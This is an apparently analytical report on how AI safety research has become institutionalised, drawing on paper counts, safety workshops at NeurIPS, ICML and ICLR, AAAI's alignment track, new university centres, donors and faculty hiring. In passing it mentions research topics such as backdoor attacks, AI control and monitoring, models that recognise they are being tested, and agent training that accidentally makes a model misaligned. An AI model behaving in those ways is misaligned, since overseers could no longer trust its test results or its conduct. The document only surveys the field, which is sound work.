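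Some of this follows from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. A study of the harm a toxicity filter does would normally be classed as ethics, even though the filter is a safety measure. They acknowledge this problem for research on race and use other indicators to reduce it, such as the words each abstract uses for racial harm. The problem also affects the comparison of 11 and 78 percent, because the rules put papers mainly about harm to people under ethics. The lack of change over time is better evidence, since the same rules applied in every year.

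Safety papers also neglect the risks that many people in the field worry about most. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together account for 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3 percent. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post by someone mainly concerned about catastrophe, says that most of the nearly 4,000 papers in its database aren't substantive. It argues that academics write papers that are new enough to earn citations and a good job, whether or not the papers make anyone safer. The post doesn't test this claim about motives, but it is still notable that two critics with such different priorities are both disappointed.

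Main-track papers are arguably a poor sample of safety research, because researchers can publish unfinished or unusual work in workshops, preprints and reports from companies and institutes. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 22 papers on control for a single year, while Silva and Oduro found 2 in six years. The review also lists 13 papers testing whether models can act autonomously, 11 on whether they understand their own situation and 6 on weapons of mass destruction. ICML 2026 included a second workshop on the safety and security of agents "in the wild" (ICML, 2026).

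The catalogue is also a selective sample. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, its compilers followed about 120 safety researchers and two forums where such researchers post, and they focused on the safety of very general AI. They collected about 300 links for 2024 and 800 for 2025, but the increase isn't a measure of growth because it came partly from searching harder. Still, the catalogue shows that research on control exists and that conference counts miss most of it.

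This reply is convincing for catastrophic risks but much less so for harm to people. The catalogue leaves out misuse and policy, and most of the work it lists is also about training, testing or monitoring models. Silva and Oduro plan to extend their analysis to journals and workshops. If the share of papers mentioning harm to people stays near 11 percent there, it will be hard to attribute the low share to the main tracks.

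## Workshops, conference tracks and a dedicated conference

Conference organisers can make room for safety research by hosting workshops on it, giving it a special track or adding it to the list of topics authors can choose when submitting a paper. Researchers can also start their own conference. All of these give the subject a regular meeting place, but some are much easier to lose than others.

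### Who approves each format

A workshop usually lasts a day and has to compete for its place again every year. At NeurIPS, a group of researchers proposes a theme, speakers and a schedule, and reviewers assess the proposal. The workshop chairs then decide by discussion, not just by adding up the scores, according to NeurIPS's guidance for 2025. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023) lists relying too heavily on a series' past success among the common faults in proposals. At ICML in 2026, the chairs sometimes gave a topic to a new group instead of the previous organisers.

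A special track is part of the main conference, so its papers are full peer-reviewed publications. The conference's organisers decide whether to run it and appoint its chairs. At AAAI, special tracks follow the same overall process as the main track, but reviewers judge the papers by different criteria, according to AAAI's *Main Technical Track*. New organisers can drop a track, but researchers can still cite its published papers and list them on their CVs.

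A subject area is a keyword on the submission form that helps organisers find suitable reviewers. Adding one requires no room, speakers or budget, so it is weak evidence of commitment. The wording can still show when organisers began to treat a topic as distinct.

A separate conference is the hardest to set up because it needs an organisation, money, reviewers and enough authors who will send good work there instead of to NeurIPS. But no other conference's chairs can cut it to make room for something else.

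### Safety workshops from 2023 to 2026

The count below includes workshops whose titles present the safety, alignment, security or interpretability of AI models in general as a main theme. It excludes workshops on a single application, such as health or robotics, and those on fairness, privacy, regulation, explainability or trustworthy AI in general. It also excludes ICLR's 2025 workshop on representational alignment, because that term refers to how similarly different systems, such as brains and neural networks, represent information.

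The NeurIPS list for 2023 comes from Lin and colleagues, and the list for 2024 comes from *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 NeurIPS total includes 55 workshops in San Diego and 8 in Mexico City. The ICLR lists come from *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023* (Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues) and *Workshops at ICLR 2025* (Sui, Alquier and colleagues). An asterisk marks a workshop with agents or reasoning in its theme.

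| Programme | All workshops | Safety workshops | Share | Themes of the safety workshops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 26 | 1 | 3.8% | Backdoor attacks and defences |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 58 | 2 | 3.4% | Backdoors in deep learning; multi-agent security* |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 56 | 6 | 10.7% | Red-teaming generative AI; pluralistic alignment; safe generative AI; interpretable AI; adversarial machine learning; safe and trustworthy agents* |
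| ICLR 2025 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | Bidirectional human-AI alignment |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 63 | 4 | 6.3% | Mechanistic interpretability; interpreting cognition in models; biosecurity safeguards; preventing unauthorised use of language models |
| ICML 2026 | 44 | 4 | 9.1% | Mechanistic interpretability; pluralistic alignment; agents in the wild*; compositional learning for safety, interpretability and agents* |
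| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 | 6 | 5.9% | Interpretability as a science; interpretability for discovery; language model security; dynamic alignment; agents in the wild*; interpreting agent behaviour* |

A backdoor is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants in a model during training and can later trigger. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to align AI with people whose values differ.

NeurIPS is the only conference with figures for every year in the table, so adding the conferences together would confuse growth with changes in coverage. The number of safety workshops at NeurIPS rose from two to six in 2024, fell in 2025 and returned to six in 2026. Because the conference expanded, six workshops were a much smaller share of the programme in 2026 than in 2024.

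The 2024 increase came too early for reasoning models to have caused it. NeurIPS closed workshop proposals on 7 June, fourteen weeks before o1-preview came out, and Salim and colleagues announced the accepted workshops on 2 August. The number of main-track safety papers also jumped that year.

These numbers are small and depend on judgement about which workshops to include. Counting the 2023 workshop on explainable AI, for example, would raise that year's total from two to three. The peak is still in 2024 if the count also includes general workshops on fairness, privacy, ethics, regulation, explainability and trustworthy AI. This wider count gives about 12 percent of the NeurIPS programme in 2023, 20 percent in 2024, 10 percent in 2025 and 11 percent in 2026.

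### What happened when agents became popular

Workshop programmes can change quickly. NeurIPS had two workshops with "agent" or "agentic" in their titles in 2023, two in 2024, four in 2025 and 22 in 2026, when they made up more than a fifth of the programme. The spurt hypothesis predicts this kind of sudden growth for safety, but here it happened in research on agents as a whole.

By 2025, organisers had also had time to respond to reasoning models. The First Workshop on Efficient Reasoning, at NeurIPS 2025, cited o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as recent progress in its description and planned to study how to run such models more efficiently. Another workshop covered the foundations of reasoning in language models. None of the four safety workshops that year had reasoning or agents as its theme.

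Safety workshops on agents became more common afterwards, rising from none at NeurIPS in 2025 to two in 2026. One of them, Agents in the Wild, held its second workshop at ICML in July 2026, and its third is scheduled for NeurIPS this December. But NeurIPS had already hosted a workshop on multi-agent security in 2023 and one on safe and trustworthy agents in 2024. Agents have become a larger part of safety workshops, but the total number of workshops has not risen above its 2024 level. The pattern is similar in conference papers, where research on agents seems to have largely replaced growth elsewhere in the field.

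Counting workshops by title can miss safety research that has spread into workshops on other subjects. The NeurIPS 2025 workshop on multi-turn interactions listed keeping a model aligned over a long conversation among its main problems. Another, on learning from unreliable data, included jailbreaks among its topics, and the workshop on coding agents aimed to advance their safe deployment. If safety is becoming an ordinary part of language model research, it may need fewer dedicated workshops, and a flat count would be a sign of success. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the work at these workshops is about safety.

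### More proposals than rooms

The number of workshops a conference accepts depends heavily on the space at its venue. ICLR accepted 40 in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, because it had two days of workshops and enough rooms, although proposals had risen by only 18 percent. It accepted 40 again in 2026, despite a further rise in proposals (ICLR, 2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
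| NeurIPS, proposals | 167 | 204 | – | 477 |
| NeurIPS, accepted | 58 | 56 | 63 | 102 |
| ICML, proposals | – | – | about 150 | 247 |
| ICML, accepted | – | – | – | 44 |
| ICLR, proposals | 51 | 103 | 122 | 151 |
| ICLR, accepted | 26 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The 2026 figures include 23 invalid proposals at NeurIPS and 16 at ICLR. Even with three host cities, NeurIPS accepted fewer than a quarter of the valid proposals, compared with about 35 percent of all proposals in 2023.

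According to ICML's account of its 2026 selection, the two chairs first reduced 247 proposals to about 70, any of which they thought would have made a great workshop. They then grouped similar proposals and cut the list to 44, so about 26 good workshops missed out for lack of space.

At least 60 of the ICML proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and many overlapped in their aims and invited speakers. The chairs accepted only a handful, to leave room for other subjects. Eight workshops in the final programme have "agent" or "agentic" in their titles, compared with about eleven if the chairs had accepted those 60 proposals at the same rate as the rest. The limit therefore made the interest in agents look somewhat smaller than it was.

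The same limits could be hiding a surge in safety proposals. ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS don't publish the number of proposals on safety, so the figures in this example are invented. If a tenth of NeurIPS proposals were about safety in both 2024 and 2026, there would have been about 20 in 2024 and 45 in 2026. With six accepted each time, the success rate for safety would have fallen from 30 to 13 percent, while the overall rate fell only from 27 to 22 percent. The chairs might have been that much harder on safety, since they try to balance subjects and say that crowded ones are more competitive. In 2024, for example, Salim and colleagues had to turn away strong proposals on large language models. If safety's share of proposals had grown a lot, the chairs would have had to be harder still.

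The number of workshops is therefore poor evidence against a modest rise in demand, and somewhat better evidence against a dramatic one. NeurIPS already collects more useful figures, since it requires the organisers of a repeat workshop to report how many submissions they received last time and how many papers they accepted. If the safety workshops published those figures, we could see whether more people were trying to take part even when the number of workshops stayed the same.

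### AAAI's special track on AI alignment

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) went beyond workshops and gave alignment its own track at its 2025 conference, AAAI-25. According to AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*, submissions opened on 8 July 2024 and full papers were due on 15 August. That deadline was four weeks before o1-preview came out, so the organisers must have planned the track, and authors had to finish their papers, before the public knew about reasoning models.

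The track's organisers wrote that as people build more capable AI systems, it becomes crucial to align the systems' goals and actions with human values. They wanted the research community to treat alignment problems as fundamental questions, on the same level as research that makes AI more capable. The track covered technical subjects such as interpretability and the oversight of very capable systems, as well as governance and ways for affected people to help choose the values that AI should follow.

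AAAI had run similar tracks before the alignment track. Its *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* introduced one for the 2023 conference. By 2024 this had become a track on safe, robust and responsible AI, according to the website of CeRAI, a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The alignment track seems to have replaced it, since the AAAI-25 call still used the old track's abbreviation in its rule on how many papers an author could submit. If the 2023 conference kept to roughly the same calendar as later ones, AAAI was already asking for papers on safe AI in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

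AAAI has renewed the alignment track twice.

| Conference | Papers due | Papers in the track | Titles mentioning agents or reasoning | Alignment keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-25 | 15 August 2024 | 66 | 5 | 12 |
| AAAI-26 | 1 August 2025 | 106 | 20 | 12 |
| AAAI-27 | 21 August 2026 | conference in February 2027 | – | 22 |

The paper counts come from the track's tables of contents (AAAI, 2025; AAAI, 2026). These list only accepted papers, so they don't show how many were submitted or whether the track became harder to get into.

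AAAI's alignment track accepted 1.6 times as many papers in its second year as in its first. Over the same period, the number of papers reviewed for the main track nearly doubled, to roughly 23,000, according to the AAAI (2026) proceedings. These figures don't show that alignment fell behind, because they compare accepted papers with submissions, and a conference short of space may accept a smaller proportion when submissions double. However, the alignment track could have grown simply because the conference did, without any new interest in alignment.

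The number of papers with "agent", "reasoning" or "chain of thought" in their titles rose from 5 to 20, accounting for about three eighths of the track's growth, while the number of other papers rose from 61 to 86. One of the new papers tested the safety of agents that operate a mobile phone, and another found that training a model to act as an agent could accidentally make it misaligned. The title search also includes older kinds of research, such as safe reinforcement learning with several agents, so it overstates the number of papers about language-model agents. Researchers with papers in the 2026 track had had almost eleven months with reasoning models.

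Some papers in the track aren't AI safety research in the narrow sense. The 2026 volume includes papers on diagnosing skin cancer, judging Chinese essays and recognising colours in images, and a 2025 paper examined how students responded to exam questions written with the help of AI. Some of these were included because "alignment" can mean almost any match between a model's output and what people want, and interpretability also covers medical explanations. The track is therefore better evidence that AAAI made room for AI safety than of how much safety research its contributors did.

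The calls for papers changed more slowly than the papers. In June 2025, nine months after o1-preview, AAAI (2025) reissued its call with the same 12 keywords and almost the same text, including a misspelling of "corrigibility", the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. AAAI (2026) made the first substantial revisions in the call for AAAI-27, dropping "superintelligence" as a keyword and adding 11 others, including prompt injection and agent security, AI control and monitoring, multi-agent systems and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. It also added questions about how to oversee AI systems that do safety research and what happens to safety tests when a model recognises that it is being tested.

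These keywords are good evidence that agents changed what the organisers thought alignment research should include. But researchers had already submitted many papers on agents and reasoning a year earlier, under the old list. Dating the change by the keywords alone would therefore place it too late, in 2026.

The track's leadership has become more academic. Two of the five chairs in its first year worked at Anthropic, while all three in the second year and both in the third worked at universities. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT is the only person who has been a chair in all three years, so we don't yet know whether the track would continue under entirely new leadership.

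### A conference for safety and ethics

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference, separate from the large AI conferences, in Paris in February 2025, less than five months after o1-preview came out. Setting up an association and organising an international meeting usually takes longer than that, so planning probably began before reasoning models were released, though the date alone doesn't prove it.

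Ethics and security already had their own conferences, such as FAccT and SaTML, but IASEAI puts safety and ethics in the same programme. Roytburg and Miller presented their study of the divide between the two fields at IASEAI's second conference, in 2026, and proposed more shared research programmes and venues as part of the remedy. A shared conference makes it likely that the two groups will hear each other's work, and a later study of co-authorship could test whether they also write papers together.

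The second conference has published proceedings, and AAAI holds the copyright. Roytburg and Miller's paper starts on page 650, so if the papers before it average twelve pages, there are more than fifty of them. Proceedings matter for institutionalization because universities judge computer scientists largely by their peer-reviewed publications. A doctoral student who presents a paper at a meeting without proceedings may make useful contacts but gain no publication, and will probably submit their best work elsewhere.

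IASEAI is still less secure than an established conference such as NeurIPS, which will meet next year whether or not anyone proposes a safety workshop. A young association has to find a venue, sponsors and authors each time. Two conferences are also too few to measure a change in growth. Submissions and attendance at the third and fourth would be more informative, especially if researchers who could publish at NeurIPS or AAAI start choosing IASEAI instead.

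## New university centres and what counts as one

A new university centre is better evidence of a lasting academic commitment to AI safety than a new workshop, because the university usually takes on a director, staff and several years of costs, while conference organisers can drop a workshop after a year. Centres are also harder to count, because their names often don't make clear what they research.

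### A rule for sorting centres

Two questions separate centres for AI safety in the narrow sense from centres for responsible AI and from general AI centres:

- **Does the centre mainly study the behaviour and risks of AI systems?** If it mainly builds AI or applies it, in medicine or farming for example, it is a general AI centre, even if safety is among its aims.
- **If so, is most of its work on AI safety in the narrow sense?** If it is, the centre belongs in the narrow group. If it mainly studies fairness, accountability or the effects of AI on society, it is a responsible AI centre.

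When the evidence about a centre conflicts, what its staff work on counts most, then its official aims, then its name. The centre must also belong to a university and be more than one professor's research group, since a group usually ends when its professor leaves.

Searching announcements for keywords easily produces errors, though it would be quicker. For example, the University of Alabama described its new AI centre under a heading that included the words "Aligning AI", but the text below was about getting seven of the university's colleges and schools to work together.

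### Hard cases

The Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), belongs in the narrow group, although its name suggests a responsible AI centre. Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research* also introduces it as one of the first American centres for ethical AI research. The only research subject among its three main aims is new technical work on the safety and security of AI models, and it also plans to test the most advanced AI systems. Its other two aims are to recruit people and to keep up links with the state's shared computing project.

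The University of Cincinnati's Center for Explainable, Ethical, and Trustworthy AI, which opened in autumn 2025, is a responsible AI centre. In computer science, "explainable" could refer to research on a model's inner workings, but here it refers to work by a five-person team from philosophy, English and the philosophy of physics. According to the University of Cincinnati's *UC to launch center focused on ethical AI*, the team will run three research projects, write school lessons on AI ethics and help start a summer camp for high school students. The director mentioned cybercrime and misinformation as reasons for concern, but the University of Cincinnati's *Humanities focused AI center launches at UC* (2025) describes the centre's subject as ethics and the humanities rather than the technology itself.

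Nebraska's AI Institute is a general AI centre. Elnes (2026), in *University of Nebraska launches AI Institute to lead in ethical innovation*, reported that it will coordinate AI research and teaching across the university system, in fields from healthcare to agriculture. Its two directors are an expert on farm robots and a professor of English. The announcement often uses the word "responsible", and the English professor spoke of AI's threats to the environment, to society and to students' intellectual development, but safety research is not the institute's main job.

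Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety, in Norway, is hard to classify. Its security half studies deliberate attacks and other intentional harm, which is narrow AI safety. Its safety half covers unintentional harm, trust and robustness, and much of that could turn out to be ordinary reliability research. On balance the centre seems to focus on narrow AI safety, but Simula is a research institute, not a university, so the centre doesn't count here. Excluding it is a little harsh, because the safety half is part of a unit that Simula runs jointly with the university OsloMet.

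The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a borderline case. Most of its people work on robots, aircraft and other autonomous machines, and two of its three faculty directors are in the aeronautics department. It lists research topics for 39 graduate students, of which four mention alignment or language models and another four are about navigation on the Moon. A few more students, such as one working on the safety of robots that run on large general-purpose models, might also qualify. Much of the rest is safety research in ETO's broad sense.

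Northwestern's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) is also a borderline case. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-safety organisation, committed $7 million over three years to set it up in 2022. Campus Technology's *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI* described a network meant to build safety and equity into machine learning design. CASMI's definition of safety therefore covers much of what others would call responsible AI.

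### Openings and closures since 2016

| Date | Event | University | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opens | UC Berkeley | Narrow |
| 2018 | Center for AI Safety opens | Stanford | Borderline |
| February 2022 | CASMI opens | Northwestern | Borderline |
| April 2024 | Future of Humanity Institute closes | Oxford | Partly narrow |
| May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre becomes Singapore's AI safety institute | Nanyang Technological University | Narrow |
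| By November 2025 | AI+Human Objectives Initiative starts | UT Austin | Narrow, short-term |
| January 2026 | Center for AI Responsibility and Research announced | Binghamton | Narrow |

The Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, studied large-scale threats to humanity, including advanced AI. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The conflict therefore began long before ChatGPT was released. The institute's closure shows that a centre can be famous in its field and still depend on the goodwill of one department.

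It is unclear when the Texas initiative began. UT Austin's *The AI+Human Objectives Initiative* lists thirteen faculty members, in fields from computer science and philosophy to journalism. On 17 November 2025, UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes* reported a grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, which funds many of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends, records $885,000 over two years for AI safety at the university. That may be an earlier grant, because its listed leaders are Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox, while the initiative's leaders in November 2025 were Knox, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald. The initiative could therefore be older than the announcement.

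Its date matters because the numbers are so small. The table below compares the periods before and after o1-preview's release.

| | January 2016 to September 2024 | September 2024 to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in years | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Narrow centres opened | 2 (0.2 a year) | 2 (0.9 a year) |
| Narrow and borderline centres opened | 4 (0.5 a year) | 2 (0.9 a year) |
| The same, if the Texas initiative began before September 2024 | 5 (0.6 a year) | 1 (0.4 a year) |

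New centres opened about four times as often as before under the strict count. If borderline centres are included, the rate doubled, but changing one uncertain date would turn that increase into a decrease.

Even if all the dates are right, this pattern could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the rate of openings changed. The later period makes up about a fifth of the whole. If centres opened at random and at a constant rate, two or more of the six would open in the later period about 35 percent of the time. For the four narrow centres alone, the figure is 19 percent.

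The comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning models from that of ChatGPT either. Three of the four narrow openings came after ChatGPT's release, and centres take a long time to set up, so an opening in early 2026 could just as easily be a response to ChatGPT as to o1-preview.

### How much the list leaves out

The list is certainly incomplete, and the true number of narrow centres could well be two or three times as high. Nobody seems to keep a register of them. Universities announce centres on their own websites, often only in the local language, and old announcements disappear. Recent openings are therefore probably easier to find than early ones, which would exaggerate any increase.

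The biggest gap in the table is China, which has no university in it, although ETO's count, which defines safety research broadly, puts Tsinghua's output second only to Carnegie Mellon's. Peking University has had a group of roughly ten people under Yaodong Yang since about 2022, but it is a professor's group rather than a centre. The rest of Asia has one entry, in Singapore, and counting it is generous because the government gave a new role to a centre that already existed. The centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras is not in the table because it belongs to the wider category.

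The list includes one European centre that closed and none that opened. Some of the new European work is outside universities, as at Simula, or under a wider label than AI safety. Denmark's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society, at the University of Copenhagen, for example, aims to help public authorities and businesses use AI for the benefit of citizens. It was in a former reception area with a couple of desks and a few office chairs when University Post reported its launch in *New AI centre launches at University of Copenhagen*.

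Opening dates can also mislead, since a centre may exist on paper long before it has many people. Nebraska launched its institute in February 2026, four months before the university's regents were due to ratify it. Using the date of the first public announcement is at least consistent, and it gives the most support to the idea that universities reacted quickly.

Professors' groups are more numerous than centres and quicker to start. Of thirteen well-known university groups working on technical safety, five began in 2022, including David Bau's interpretability group at Northeastern University. Only one, Shi Feng's at George Washington University, began between 2023 and September 2025. These dates may not show that the founding of new groups really peaked in 2022, before ChatGPT had any effect, because people outside a university take a while to notice a new group, and some of the dates seem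 to mark when a professor took up the subject.

It can also be unclear whether a group has closed. At least one count of safety organisations listed New York University's Alignment Research Group as having ended in 2024. But NYU (2026) described the group as active in an announcement dated 30 July, and reported that Microsoft had given it $25,000 for work on language models.

### From proposal to opening in New York

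Binghamton's centre is the largest new commitment on the list, and its origins predate reasoning models. In January 2024 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed Empire AI, a consortium that would give the state's universities shared computing power for AI research. The planned investment was $400 million, according to Route Fifty's *New York governor pledges to 'shape the trajectory' of AI development* (2024). The state passed the budget for it that spring. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024) announced the start on 11 October, a month after o1-preview came out.

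The safety centre followed on 21 January 2026. A group of donors gave $30 million and SUNY added $25 million, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate and co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, led the donors. He also chairs the board of Empire AI, the consortium that supplies the centre's computers. The $55 million is about ten times what CHAI received from its main funder at its launch in 2016. However, SUNY's share is capital funding, which normally pays for buildings and equipment, not salaries.

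SUNY presented it as the first independent AI research centre at any American public university. Whether that is true depends on what "independent" means, since Berkeley is also a public university and had hosted CHAI for nearly ten years.

The reason given in January was that people need to be able to trust AI before society can fully benefit from it. Hochul said the centre would give New Yorkers confidence in how AI was developed and used, particularly in public services. Secunda wanted rigorous tests of how advanced models behave in real settings. The announcement did not mention reasoning models or agents.

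By its launch on 10 November, the centre had become the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, with a statewide role and a greater emphasis on the most powerful systems. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) quoted Hochul as saying that the stakes were too high to take AI companies at their word. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) listed the centre's tasks as testing frontier systems independently, doing scientific research and training safety experts.

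State law is the most obvious explanation for the change. On the same day, New York opened a portal where large AI developers can register under the RAISE Act, its law on safety and transparency for frontier AI. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) noted that the new requirements begin in January. A state that asks companies for safety reports has a practical use for scientists who can check them. The July attack on Hugging Face came too late to prompt the centre's founding, but it may also have made testing seem more urgent, and an existing centre can change its plans quickly.

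The centre's staffing is less impressive than its budget. SUNY began a national search for a leader and affiliated faculty in January. Ten months later the centre had two interim directors, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia, neither from Binghamton. It will draw on more than 80 researchers, but they will stay at their home institutions and use Empire AI's computers, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026). Most of them presumably had their jobs already, so it would be a mistake to count the 80 people the centre hopes to coordinate as new safety researchers.

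Older centres also have long lists of affiliates. CHAI lists ten professors. Four are at other universities, and a fifth is still listed as moving to Princeton in July 2018. Two of the Berkeley professors work mainly on health, inequality and public policy. Such lists show who has some connection with a centre, but they are poor evidence of how many people it employs or how much time those people spend on safety.

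### Two years of planning at Simula

Simula established its centre in February 2026 and planned the official opening for April. It said in its announcement that the project had been in the works for nearly two years, so planning must have begun around spring 2024, several months before o1-preview. The centre was therefore not a response to reasoning models, although its launch date alone could suggest that it was.

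Events in 2025 seem to have strengthened the case for going ahead. Simula won a national research centre on sustainable, risk-averse and ethical AI, and got funding for a network on trustworthy AI and security with two universities. It also released Simpleaudit, an open-source tool for checking the safety of AI systems. Michael Riegler, one of the centre's two leaders, helped write it. The other leader, Leon Moonen, runs the security half.

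The announcement gave no budget or staff numbers. Simula justified the centre by saying that AI is becoming part of digital infrastructure, which increases the risks from misuse and unintended consequences. It also wants to advise the Norwegian authorities on national security. Like Binghamton's first announcement, Simula's did not mention reasoning models or agents. Riegler spoke of existing risks and others that will emerge as more people adopt AI. ChatGPT would have been enough to prompt that concern, even without reasoning models.

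An omission from a press release is weak evidence. Universities write press releases for donors, politicians and local newspapers, so a founder who was worried about agents might still have talked about trust. Internal proposals would be much better evidence, because in them founders have to explain to a committee why the university should act now.

Agents are easier to find in the plans of smaller projects. The Texas initiative particularly emphasises how AI agents make decisions. However, Wolman (2025), in *Good Systems Scholar Refines Alignment Research*, described its grant as supporting basic research on the beliefs, values and decisions of artificial agents. Philosophers and computer scientists were studying agents in that general sense long before language models could use tools.

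The clearest case is a research group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, in Germany. The group studies autonomous agents built on language models, and its leader, Maksym Andriushchenko, arrived in September 2025 and received $1 million from Coefficient Giving, according to the institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*. A new group leader can pick a current topic more easily than a centre can, because a centre's description has to be broad enough to satisfy donors and several departments for years.

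### Donors and public money

Several of these centres could open only once private donors supported them. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, reported that Open Philanthropy gave CHAI $5,555,550 for research on teaching AI systems what people really want. The same foundation, since renamed, supports the Texas initiative and the Tübingen group. Binghamton's centre depended on a wealthy graduate interested in AI, and Northwestern's on a product-safety organisation that had been working with the university since 2020.

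This makes it hard to read a trend from opening dates, because a change of priorities at one foundation could produce several centres in a year, or none, without any change in what academics want to study. It also makes some of the new structures fragile. Wolman described the Texas initiative as lasting two years and as a bridge between academic research and the AI safety movement influenced by effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. If the foundation doesn't renew the grant, the professors will keep their jobs, but the initiative may stop. A centre with an endowment or permanent university posts would be much more secure, and such posts are better evidence of commitment than the opening of a centre.

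Public research money became less reliable in the United States over the same period. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than a thousand grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half. None of the announcements for the centres discussed here cites such cuts as a reason for opening, delaying or closing. Hochul's complaint in November that the federal government was failing to act was about AI safety and holding technology companies to account, not research budgets.

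The American centres with known funders had little federal money to lose. A foundation paid for most of CHAI at the start, Underwriters Laboratories supported CASMI, and donors and the state paid for Binghamton's centre. Federal cuts could have made private money more important, since a donor can give while a public agency is cancelling grants, but this is speculation. The opposite effect is just as plausible, because a university that has lost NSF grants has less money to match a donor's gift and less reason to promise new posts.

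Cincinnati's centre received $498,430, about three quarters of its initial funding, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. The college added roughly $165,000. Federal cuts did not stop the centre from opening in autumn 2025, although the endowment had cancelled more than a thousand existing grants that April.

A list of centre openings may not show the main damage from cuts. If an NSF reviewer liked a proposal for an alignment centre in 2025 but the agency had no money for it, there would be no announcement. NSF doesn't publish the proposals it turns down, so it isn't possible to say how many safety centres the cuts prevented, if any.

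## Faculty hires and departures

Permanent professorships outlast the grants that many centres depend on, so if universities are making AI safety a lasting part of their work, they should eventually create new professorships in it. Those appointments will come late, because a department needs more than a year to propose a post and fill it.

### From approval to the first day of work

American universities mostly hire professors once a year. Texas Christian University's *Assistant/Associate/Full Professor in Computer Science* (2025) is a typical ad. The university posted it on 15 October 2025, planned to start reviewing applications on 17 November, and sought two professors to begin in autumn 2026. Both posts were tenure-track, so they become permanent if the professor passes a review after several years.

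Other departments keep to roughly the same calendar. According to Grinnell's *CS Faculty Hiring*, applicants for autumn 2027 had to apply by 2 October 2026 to be guaranteed consideration for the first interviews. The University of Texas at Austin opened its latest season in October and interviews early applicants the same autumn, according to UT Computer Science's *Faculty Recruiting*. Some searches run later. On 26 November 2024, BGSU's *CS Open Positions* (2024) still invited applications for three posts starting the next August. A few can move faster. In October 2024, Worcester Polytechnic Institute advertised a post through the Computing Research Association (CRA, 2024) with a start in January or August 2025.

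Before a department can advertise a faculty post, it has to persuade a dean to fund a position that may last decades. It usually does this in the spring or summer before the ad appears.

| Usual step | Start in autumn 2025 | Start in autumn 2026 | Start in autumn 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean approves the post | by summer 2024 | by summer 2025 | by summer 2026 |
| Department advertises | autumn 2024 | autumn 2025 | autumn 2026 |
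| Interviews and offers | winter and spring 2025 | winter and spring 2026 | winter and spring 2027 |

By the time o1-preview came out in September 2024, deans had usually approved the posts that would begin in autumn 2025. Reasoning models could still influence whom a department chose, since a committee with a general post in machine learning might have preferred a candidate who studied how models reason. But the first posts that departments could have created because of reasoning models mostly began this autumn. Posts created because of the July attack on Hugging Face will mostly begin in autumn 2028.

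Most new assistant professors in computing also chose their research area long before reasoning models existed. In CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, which covers computing departments in 2025, 38 percent of them came from recent postdoctoral jobs, 34 percent from other universities, and only 17 percent straight from a doctorate.

### Advertised posts in computer science

Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute has tracked for more than a decade what kinds of professors computer science departments advertise for. The 2023 edition, *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2022), uses ads collected from four job sites and a mailing list between August and mid-November 2022. It counts only tenured and tenure-track posts in departments that teach computer science, which excludes lecturers and posts in other departments, such as electrical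 engineering.

Many ads name several fields, so Wills divides each post among them. An ad for one person in security, machine learning, robotics or human-computer interaction adds a quarter of a post to each. If an ad just says "multiple positions", Wills counts four posts at a university ranked in the American top 100 and three anywhere else. This rule accounts for 321 of the 965 posts in the 2023 edition, or a third, so the totals are approximate.

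The 2023 edition also gives two different figures for AI. The abstract says AI, data mining and machine learning made up 18 percent of posts, and CRA repeated this in its summary. The body of the report gives 16 percent, and uses 18 percent for AI's share of all the topics mentioned in ads. The lower figure is very probably right, because AI, data science and databases together made up 30 percent of posts, and data science alone 12 percent. An AI share of 18 percent would leave almost nothing for databases.

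| Edition | Ads posted | Institutions | Posts | AI share | Security share | AI posts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | autumn 2022 | 437 | 965 | 16% | 19% | 154 |
| 2024 | autumn 2023 | 423 | 865 | 21% | 18% | 182 |
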